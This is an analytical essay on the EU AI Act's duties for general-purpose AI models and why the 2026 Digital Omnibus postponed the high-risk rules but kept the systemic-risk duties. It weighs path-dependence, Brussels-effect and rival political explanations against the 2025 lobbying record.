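# Simplification of the EU AI Act and the survival of its duties on general-purpose AI models

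## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every Member State without the need for national laws, and it also applies to companies from outside the EU that offer AI there. Its duties begin in stages, and in 2025, when most stages were still to come, governments and companies pressed the EU to pause the Act or cut it back.

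Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI (AI Omnibus for short), amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, but kept the safety duties on the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is unclear why the model duties survived when the other rules were postponed. One possible explanation, the lock-in explanation, is that developers and other jurisdictions had already adapted to the model duties, so removing them would have achieved little. Whether that is right depends partly on what the duties are, when they began and what it takes to change them.

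### Systems and models

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, and how strict the duties are depends on the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act lists some of these uses, and Annex I covers those involving products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name) must manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement.

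Chapter V of the AI Act is devoted to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into many products. If a German software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on an American company's language model, the German firm is the provider of a high-risk system and answers to a national authority. The American company is the provider of a general-purpose model and answers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has exclusive competence over model providers and exercises it through its AI Office. Only the German firm therefore benefits from a delay to the high-risk rules.

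Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, gives a ceiling of 7% of worldwide annual turnover for national penalties and 3% for penalties on model providers. The 7% ceiling is for banned practices. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the ceiling is 3%, the same as for model providers.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which cannot be measured directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use a rough test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. A model passes if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is about the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters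 on a large amount of data. A model that passes the test but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Articles 51 to 55

Article 51 defines a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It covers models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from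 a panel of scientists.

The threshold was meant to cover very few companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and the number of developers at "a handful". As training costs fall and the most advanced models improve, the threshold will not remain limited to a few companies unless it is updated. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold is already under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

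Article 52 governs notification and the disputes that can follow from it. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers: to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training content. The copyright policy must cover rights holders who have reserved their works against text and data mining. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties, but not the other two, unless their model carries systemic risk, in which case all four apply. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

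Article 55 holds the systemic-risk duties, the ones whose survival needs explaining. In the text that the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, there are four:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
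- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The four duties take up little more than a dozen lines. Article 55 does not list required tests or set a level of risk at which a provider must withhold a model. A company in 2024 could not have learned from the Act what it would have to do day to day.

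### The Code of Practice

The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

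The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation required under Article 53, including details of training data and energy consumption. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to collect data without bypassing paywalls, keep their crawlers off piracy sites and give rights holders a way to complain. These two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

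In that third chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, turn the four duties into ten commitments. The central one is a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Signatories must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
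- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each of these, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for tests that understate what the model can do and for safeguards that fail.

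Each signatory decides for itself what "acceptable" means. It must justify its criteria to the AI Office and keep up with the state of the art, but the drafters set no common threshold, so two signatories could set different ones. The security commitment is more specific and requires companies to plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model weaker than one anybody can already download is exempt from this commitment, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

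The second main document is the model report, which the company sends to the AI Office and which covers one model or several closely related ones. It contains the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and a detailed argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company attaches any reports by independent outside evaluators or explains why it used none. If assessing or reducing the risks requires a public summary, the company publishes one with sensitive material removed.

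Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers that sign a code of practice "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance, which is a smaller benefit than some summaries suggest. King & Spalding credit signatories with a rebuttable presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities would have to treat them as compliant until someone proved otherwise. The Act grants that presumption for following European harmonised standards, which are formal technical norms, and not for signing a code. Samwald and colleagues themselves write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

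The benefits of signing the Code of Practice are mostly practical. The European Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, where the Member States sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Most of the large developers signed. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it must still meet its duties under the Act and loses the easiest way to show that it does.

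The 2024 wording of Article 56(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allowed the Commission to give an approved code "general validity" across the EU, which is a separate and more formal step than finding a code adequate.

### One model, from plan to incident

An imaginary case shows how the Act and the Code work together. A Californian developer plans to train a language model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.

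The developer settles this plan on 2 March 2026. Under Article 52, it must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it knows that the model will exceed the compute threshold, so by 16 March. Training may hardly have started by then. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, since they have to reserve the machines in advance. The notification contains the estimate to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10^25, and the method used to calculate it.

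Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, yet a developer can already have a duty to notify during that period. The provider also has to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's "lifecycle", which under the Commission's guidelines begins at the start of the main training run. A court could read the exemption more broadly than the Commission does.

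The developer may object to the classification. "High-impact" means level with the most advanced models, and a model of this size might well trail them by 2026. The developer could submit benchmark forecasts to show that its model will not match them. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with Article 55, not as grounds for exemption from it.

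If the developer has signed the Code, it must approve its safety framework internally within four weeks of notifying (by 13 April if it notified on the last day) and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. While training continues, the developer runs quick, mostly automated tests at points it has chosen and justified in advance. Before release, it completes a full cycle of identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the cycle.

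If a company puts a model on sale in the EU on 1 September 2026, its model report is due by the same day. The company can submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and has received an interim report containing the core of the safety argument. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

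On 5 October the developer learns that criminals used the model to carry out a serious attack on a payroll company's servers. A signatory has until 10 October, five days later, to send the AI Office a first report. The report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the developer's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If the developer has resolved it by 20 November, the final report is due by 19 January 2027. The first deadline would have been two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

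Nearly all of these deadlines come from the Code. The Act itself sets only the two-week limit for notification and a requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths and harm to health, infrastructure failures, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and damage to property or the environment. It does not list cyberattacks, which the Code adds. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it didn't have to report the payroll attack unless the damage was serious enough to fit one of the Act's own categories. So when the AI Omnibus left Article 55 unchanged, it preserved a short and rather open text, and much of what companies do from week to week under that text is based on the Code, which is voluntary.

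### The timetable of 2024

Article 113 of the Act fixes when each part applies. The version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* is the one from 2024:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
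| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I); deadline for older models |

A transitional rule in Article 111 gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirm. The AI Omnibus has since moved the two dates for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

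The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Chapter V, which contains these duties, is on Article 113's list of parts that apply early. Chapter IX, which gives the Commission its powers to investigate model providers, is not on the list, so it applied from the general date of August 2026. Article 113 also expressly excludes the article on fines from early application. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines and have a model restricted or withdrawn, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

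The order of these dates suggests an alternative to the lock-in explanation, which is that the model duties survived because they already applied. When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the model duties had applied for three and a half months, and the first high-risk duties were still more than eight months away. Those who wanted to "stop the clock" were asking for a delay to duties that had not yet begun. By November, the duties in Article 55 had begun, whether or not companies had built anything around them. The Commission's powers to enforce Article 55, however, were also still more than eight months away, and the legislators could have postponed those powers without changing the duties.

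### How the EU amends a law

Changing the text of the Act, known in Brussels as reopening it, requires a new law, which only the Commission can propose. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each adopts its own position and can add changes the Commission did not propose. A Council position normally needs the support of 55% of the Member States, representing 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet in closed sessions, called trilogues, to agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council must both formally adopt that text before it is published in the EU's Official Journal and enters into force. The AI Omnibus was adopted on 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. Trilogues can produce provisions that were in neither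 Parliament's nor the Council's position, as happened with the AI Act's codes of practice for general-purpose models. There is no public record of those talks, so the reasons for the final agreement are hard to trace.

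## Theories of why a regulation survives pressure

There is no public record of the trilogues, so anyone asking why the systemic-risk duties survived has to work out what else would be true if each possible explanation were right, then look for evidence of it. The lock-in explanation takes the longest to set out because it is a chain of steps, and it fails if any step fails.

### How adaptation could protect a rule

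Once a duty takes effect, companies hire staff and build procedures to meet it, and other governments write similar duties into their own laws. Repealing the duty after that would save companies little, because they have already made the investment and would still have to do most of the same work under the other laws. Few companies therefore press for repeal, and lawmakers who want to cut something turn to the rules that people are complaining about.

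Political scientists call processes of this kind path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves the term for cases where each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the cost of switching to some once-plausible alternative keeps rising. He takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this effect, and all four could apply to the testing of AI models:

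- Set-up costs are high. A developer that has built a testing team gets more out of it with every model the team tests.
- People learn by doing, so a company's tenth model report takes less work than its first.
- Coordination pays. A common format for safety reports becomes more useful as more evaluators, customers and regulators accept it.
- Expectations can fulfil themselves. Companies prepare for a duty they expect to last, and their preparation helps it to last.

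The expectation that a rule will be postponed can also make postponement more likely. It gives companies a reason to wait, and lawmakers find it easier to postpone a duty that nobody has prepared for.

Pierson also offers a simpler explanation, that political institutions favour the status quo. Lawmakers often make their decisions hard to reverse in order to bind their successors. This bias would protect a law even if no company had adapted to it, so survival alone is not evidence of lock-in. But it probably protected the AI Act less than usual in 2026, because the AI Omnibus had already reopened the text.

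Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, followed major American reforms after they were enacted and found that the durable ones had broken up the old alliance of interests around a policy and given new groups a stake. In a review of the book, *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) compares two of its cases. Airline deregulation lasted because companies that had lived off the old rules failed while new ones invested under the new rules. The procurement reforms of the 1990s, which Kelman had led, were less secure because the groups that disliked them were still there. Congress repealed a 1988 reform of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, after protests that it charged them premiums immediately for benefits that would come later, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, call it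 self-reinforcing feedback when a policy builds its own support and self-undermining feedback when it provokes opposition.

It is unclear which pattern fits Article 55. As with the Medicare reform, its costs are immediate, while its main benefit, preventing accidents, is hard to see. Its opponents haven't disappeared either, since the companies that disliked the duties in 2024 are largely the ones that must now meet them. Independent evaluators and compliance lawyers gain a stake in the duties, but they are a small constituency. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) warn against assuming that any law creates its own support, an effect they call "contingent, conditional, and contested". They add that opponents can leave a law on the books but starve it of resources, so the policy may not survive even if the text does.

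### Why other governments might copy the duties

The usual theory for the part of the chain that runs through other countries is the "Brussels effect". Bradford named it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and restated it more briefly in *Exporting Standards* (2014). A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU rules. The de facto effect occurs if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, so the company follows the EU rules everywhere, though no other government requires it. A de jure effect follows if other governments put the rules into law. Companies that already comply have a reason to lobby for this at home, because their purely domestic competitors would then bear the same costs.

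Whether one version for all markets is cheaper depends on the kind of cost. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) separates fixed costs, which a company has already borne once it complies in the EU, from variable costs, which grow as it extends compliance to more customers. Content moderation is largely a variable cost, and the paper cites a report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators. The systemic-risk duties seem to involve mostly fixed costs. A developer can evaluate a model once for all markets, and it must protect the same files from theft wherever its customers live. The cost of incident reporting probably grows with use. However, companies do split their products when it is cheap to do so. In 2021, for example, WhatsApp introduced some of the most criticised parts of a privacy update only for users outside Europe.

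There is little evidence that companies then lobby other governments to copy the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung found one clear case, an EU scheme for environmental management that European companies helped turn into the international standard ISO 14001 in 1996. They also note that the heads of Alphabet and Apple and a senior Microsoft executive called for an American privacy law after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, but they could not tell how much the companies lobbied for one. A Cato Institute review of Bradford's later book makes the stronger claim that American technology firms lobbied Congress to use the GDPR as a template.

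The lock-in explanation depends less on why another government passed a similar law than on whether it did. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that lawmakers in two places may pass similar laws because they share a concern. Such a law reduces the savings from EU repeal just as much as one copied from the EU.

A bigger gap in the argument is that Bradford's theory explains how EU rules spread but gives no reason for the EU to keep them. She writes that most foreign companies "vehemently oppose" EU regulations, often while applying them worldwide, and gives the EU's chemicals law as an example. A developer could likewise follow Article 55 in every market and still lobby to abolish it. Bradford also expects the main check on EU rules to come from divisions inside the EU, and the pressure on the AI Act had to succeed there.

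### What repeal would save

An example with invented numbers shows when a company would bother. Suppose a developer has spent €20 million on setting up its compliance with the systemic-risk duties and now pays €10 million a year to keep it going. Other laws, or its own safety practice, would require part of this work even without the EU duties. Call that part the overlap. The annual saving from repeal is then

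annual saving = annual cost × (1 − overlap).

| Overlap | Annual cost that continues | Annual saving from repeal | Saving from a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | €7 million | €3 million | €6 million |
| 20% | €2 million | €8 million | €16 million |

The table leaves out the €20 million because the developer has already spent it, whether the duties stay or go. This sunk cost gives the developer no reason to defend the duties. Pierson thinks the term "sunk cost" is misleading for path dependence, because there the earlier investment keeps producing benefits, and anyone who switches to an alternative has to invest again. That is a good argument against replacing one set of rules with another, but a weaker one against deleting rules, since a company needs no new investment to stop filing reports.

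Past spending does remove one reason for a company to oppose a duty. If the duty were dropped, a competitor that had not yet started preparing would also save the set-up cost, minus any part of the €20 million that other laws would make it spend anyway. Companies therefore have more to gain from stopping a duty before they prepare for it than after.

A large enough overlap makes lobbying for repeal unprofitable. Suppose that compliance costs the developer €10 million a year, that a €2 million lobbying campaign raises the chance of repeal by ten percentage points, and that the developer counts five years of savings. With an overlap of 70%, repeal would save €3 million a year, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 5 × €3 million, or €1.5 million, which is less than the campaign costs. With an overlap of 20%, repeal would save €8 million a year, so the expected gain is €4 million and the campaign is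 worth its cost.

The arithmetic leaves out two things that make lock-in less likely. First, work counts as overlap only if the developer would continue it after repeal. If a developer runs certain tests because the EU requires them and would drop them within a year of repeal, then repeal saves it the cost of those tests, even if its published policy firmly commits it to them. Second, a developer that would do the same work anyway still gains from repeal. It would no longer risk fines or face the AI Office's demands for access, and it could decide later to stop the tests. For a large company, that freedom may well be worth more than €3 million a year.

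### Indifference is not support

High overlap gives a company a reason to stay out of the argument and spend its lobbying budget on rules that cost it more, but no reason to speak up for the duties. A company that actively defends a rule needs another motive, and the best-known candidate comes from the economics of competition.

Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can profit from a rule that makes its own product more expensive, provided the rule hurts its competitors more. They modelled a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new product standard raises the small firms' cost of making each extra unit by €4. They cut their output, and the market price rises by €2. If the standard adds less than €2 to the dominant firm's average cost, that firm earns more on every unit it was already selling.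 The price rises more when customers have few alternatives, and the strategy can be profitable even if the small firms stay in business.

The theory of raising rivals' costs fits Article 55 poorly in one respect, because the article exempts the smallest competitors and puts the burden on large developers. An established company could still have this motive toward rivals above the threshold or about to cross it, if it can spread the cost of a safety team over far more revenue than a newcomer can. But a safety team is largely a fixed cost, and the classic model is about variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost does not make each extra unit more expensive, so here it would help the established company mainly by keeping newcomers out.

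A developer may have other motives. It may think that EU compliance reassures customers, prefer one European rule to differing national ones, or believe that its competitors would cut corners without the duties.

Companies that are indifferent to the systemic-risk duties should lobby differently from companies that support them. An indifferent company leaves the duties out of its demands, or mentions them without making them a priority. A company that wants the duties says so in consultations and opposes amendments that would weaken them, despite some disadvantage to itself. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company may also keep quiet when it expects to lose or is lobbying in private.

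If the lock-in theory is right, developers whose duties under the Act overlap most with requirements elsewhere should have pressed least for relief. Complaints should have centred on requirements with no counterpart elsewhere, such as giving the AI Office unredacted documents. Other EU laws with high overlap should also have been safer from cuts. The popular version of the theory holds that companies' advance spending itself protects a rule. If lawmakers cut back laws that companies had spent heavily to prepare for but that had little overlap, that would refute the popular version but not the version based on overlap.

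### Six rival explanations

Each of the following could account for the outcome without any help from lock-in, and several could be true together.

**The duties already applied.** If this is the reason, the postponements should closely match the dates on which duties were due to apply, and duties already in application should have survived even if they were costly or overlapped with other rules. A single duty that lawmakers cut after it had begun to apply would count against this explanation. It also explains why lawmakers didn't delay the duties better than why they didn't repeal them, because they can repeal a duty at any time.

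**Compliance tools existed.** The duties on general-purpose models may have survived because developers already had the Code of Practice to help them comply, while the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were unfinished. If so, supporters of delaying the high-risk duties should have given the missing standards as their main reason, and lawmakers should have tied the new dates to the time needed to finish them. Complaints about the model duties should also have faded once the Code came out, except among companies that refused to sign it.

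**Few companies bear the duties, and most of them are foreign.** Siegmann and Anderljung expect large firms in a concentrated industry to lobby more effectively because they can organise more easily, so this explanation has to rest on where the companies are. High-risk rules reach banks, manufacturers and employers in every Member State, while the largest model developers have most of their staff and owners outside the EU. If this explanation is right, European trade associations should have lobbied mostly on the high-risk rules, and the governments most hostile to the model duties should have been those with a promising developer of their own.

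**The Commission was protecting its own powers.** It has exclusive competence over model providers, and only it could propose the amending law. Pierson describes how those who hold authority can use it to change the rules and gain more. If this was its motive, the Commission would have proposed no changes to the model duties, asked for a larger role for the AI Office and kept August 2026 as the start of its enforcement powers. An offer to postpone those powers would be strong evidence against this explanation. Even if the explanation fits, it does not show why Parliament and the Council, which could have added cuts of their own, did not.

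**Yielding would have looked like giving in to Washington.** Bradford recounts that the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and accepted American retaliation instead. This shows that the EU can resist American pressure, but European consumers' dislike of the beef may be enough to explain why it did, so the case doesn't show that pressure makes the EU more stubborn. If pressure backfired here, the US government must have attacked the duties on general-purpose models before the decision, and European politicians should have defended them as a matter of independence. EU laws that Washington attacked should also have fared better than similar laws it ignored.

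**Concern about AI dangers rose.** Lawmakers may have kept the duties because they had come to think them more necessary. If so, they should have cited new capabilities or incidents, and support should have grown after those events. Some of them should also have tried to strengthen Article 55, since newly worried people rarely settle for leaving a text unchanged. Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist David Mayhew's view that whether a new policy seems to work matters "perhaps most of all", but lawmakers can't have been reacting to the duties' success, because the Commission had no power to enforce them until several weeks after the AI Omnibus was adopted.

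### Evidence that would separate them

These theories make many of the same predictions, but they differ on the duties within Chapter V of the Act, which makes those duties a useful test. The Article 53 duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of training content began on the same day as the systemic-risk duties. The Commission enforces both sets, and by August 2025 providers had a compliance tool for each. If the calendar, the tools or the Commission's interests determined which duties survived, the copyright and training-content duties should have been as safe as the systemic-risk duties. Under the lock-in theory, the duties with more overlap would be safer. Under the fear-of-AI theory, the duties that deal with dangerous capabilities would be safer, even if companies were still fighting them.

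Any explanation of why the duties survived must also fit the dates. A foreign statute enacted between the Commission's proposal in November 2025 and the final vote in July 2026 could have influenced the negotiations, but not the proposal unless the Commission expected it. Anything that companies or governments built after July 2026 may make the duties harder to remove in future, but it cannot explain why they survived.

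## Who asked for a pause, and for which duties

At first, the campaign against the AI Act targeted the duties on general-purpose models. In July 2025 a large group of European companies asked the Commission to postpone them for two years, together with the high-risk rules. By February 2026 two of the main trade associations were asking to delay other parts of the Act but not the model duties, while Meta still wanted a pause for everything. The lock-in explanation predicts that demands would shrink, but so do several rival explanations. Knowing when each group stopped asking to delay the model duties, and what reasons it gave, would help distinguish between them.

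### Draghi, Washington and the national governments

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, supplied many of the campaign's arguments. Out-Law News' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) summarises his September 2024 report on European competitiveness as urging the EU to cut regulation, particularly for technology companies. One of his examples was the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, the extra requirements for general-purpose models above a compute threshold that some leading models had already crossed. He criticised the duties themselves, eleven months before they began to apply.

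A year later, Draghi had a narrower target. On 16 September 2025, he spoke at a conference that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen hosted to mark the report's anniversary (European Commission, *One Year After the Draghi Report*). He called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty", as Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported for Euronews. He wanted to pause the high-risk rules, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*. He told the conference that the codes most major developers had signed had helped to clarify responsibilities. Draghi had no compliance costs of his own, so money already spent could explain his change of target only through what companies told him. The explanation based on compliance tools fits the change better, since the Code of Practice had come out in the meantime.

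The American government's criticism was broader. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He complained about two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR. The US Mission to the EU came closer to the model duties in April, when it wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code, according to Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) lists the US government among those pressing the EU in the weeks before July.

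The US government had therefore criticised at least the details of the model duties before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus. This partly fits the idea that the EU kept the duties to avoid giving in to American pressure, but in its public defence in July 2025 the Commission cited legal deadlines, not the EU's independence.

Several EU governments asked for a delay in June 2025. Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, raised a possible pause at a meeting of telecommunications ministers, and Czechia asked for at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In its paper, Poland suggested a stop-the-clock law like the one that had just delayed EU rules on sustainability reporting and due diligence, and Out-Law News reports that it mentioned the AI Act's enforcement provisions as a candidate. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI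 Act* (2025) summarises Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, as arguing that Europe could fall behind if the rollout continued under these conditions.

These three governments wanted to delay the Act in general. They did not include France, home to Mistral, Europe's leading developer of language models. Their calls therefore do little to support the idea that governments attacked the model duties to protect a national developer.

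### The letters of July 2025

According to MLex, a group of European technology executives, founders and investors asked on 1 July for a pause until the law was clearer, citing the Code's delay. This is probably the letter from more than 30 start-ups that SiliconANGLE describes. Its signatories called the Act a "rushed ticking time bomb" and feared that unclear rules on general-purpose models would lead to a patchwork of national regulation. That fear makes most sense for companies that build applications on other companies' models, because national authorities supervise them but not model developers.

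The better-known letter, "Stop the Clock", came out on 3 July. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 110 organisations led by the American investment firm General Catalyst, organised it. The signatories asked von der Leyen and three other commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. They named both the high-risk duties, which would have moved to August 2028, and the duties on general-purpose models, which would have moved to August 2027.

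The signatories wanted a pause so that companies could implement the rules and lawmakers could simplify them. Their specific complaint about models was that the Code had not appeared, although the duties were only a month away. The Code came out a week later. That answered the complaint but not the letter's request for simpler rules, which also covered models. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons quoted by Out-Law News, thought the signatories accepted the need for regulation and were asking for legal certainty.

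The letter came too late to stop the model duties from starting, because the EU would have had 30 days to propose, negotiate and adopt an amending law. The first high-risk duties were still thirteen months away, so the Commission could realistically grant only the request to delay those duties before they applied.

Press reports disagree about how many people signed. SiliconANGLE, following the Financial Times, counted the chief executives of 44 companies, while Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* gives 49 business leaders. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 names, 46 from companies and four from associations or initiatives. Eight more signatories joined later, so the list on the organisers' website now has 58. The correct figure for early July is therefore 50, and the lower counts probably come from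 earlier lists or leave out the associations.

Most of the signatories use AI models rather than develop them. They include Airbus, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, also signed, but none of the large American developers did.

A company like Carrefour could still have reason to care about the model duties. SiliconANGLE reported that many European executives feared that using large language models would bring them under rules meant for the biggest technology companies, and that they worried especially about liability for copyright infringement. These fears have little to do with testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting serious incidents. The letter is good evidence that European businesses wanted the model duties delayed, but weaker evidence that they objected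 to the systemic-risk duties in particular, since hardly any of them would have had to meet those.

### The Commission's answer and the case against delay

On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press briefing that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. IAPP reports that he was referring to the Commission's legal obligation to keep to the Act's deadlines.

The refusal left room for a later delay. Another spokesperson told Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the coming omnibus. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* likewise reported that the Commission was refusing a general grace period "at this stage". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told Politico that she would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, and that this would depend on whether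 the standards were ready. For models, she had instead promised a few days earlier that the Code would come out before the duties began.

So by early July 2025 the Commission was already treating the two sets of rules differently, and the difference had to do with compliance tools. No provider had to meet the systemic-risk duties for another month, so any lock-in that influenced the Commission at this stage can only have come from work that developers had begun in advance.

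On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals replied to the campaign in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and the digital-rights network EDRi. They opposed any delay or reopening, and warned that even "targeted changes" could grow, as had happened when an earlier omnibus weakened the EU's sustainability laws. They also rejected the argument that missing standards justified a delay, because they held industry participants mainly responsible for the standards being late.

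The signatories defended the Act as a protection for fundamental rights and consumers. They brought up general-purpose models only to criticise the Code, which they thought industry had influenced too much. They mentioned neither Article 55 nor dangerous capabilities. This counts slightly against the idea that concern about AI dangers saved the systemic-risk duties, since these prominent defenders of the Act had other concerns.

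Some lawmakers were more open to a delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said at an event IAPP co-hosted that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the Act of momentum it needed.

### Trade associations before and after the Code

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the technology industry, published detailed demands both before and after the model duties began. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), from 4 June, it proposed that each high-risk requirement should apply only 12 months after the relevant harmonised standard came out. The people drafting the standards expected the first in mid-2026 at the earliest, and the full set no sooner than December 2026. DIGITALEUROPE asked for no similar postponement of the model duties, but it did want to limit them:

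- Models already on the market would be exempt unless the provider changed them so much that they became distinct models.
- A company that adapts another company's model would count as a model provider only if the result was a new general-purpose model.
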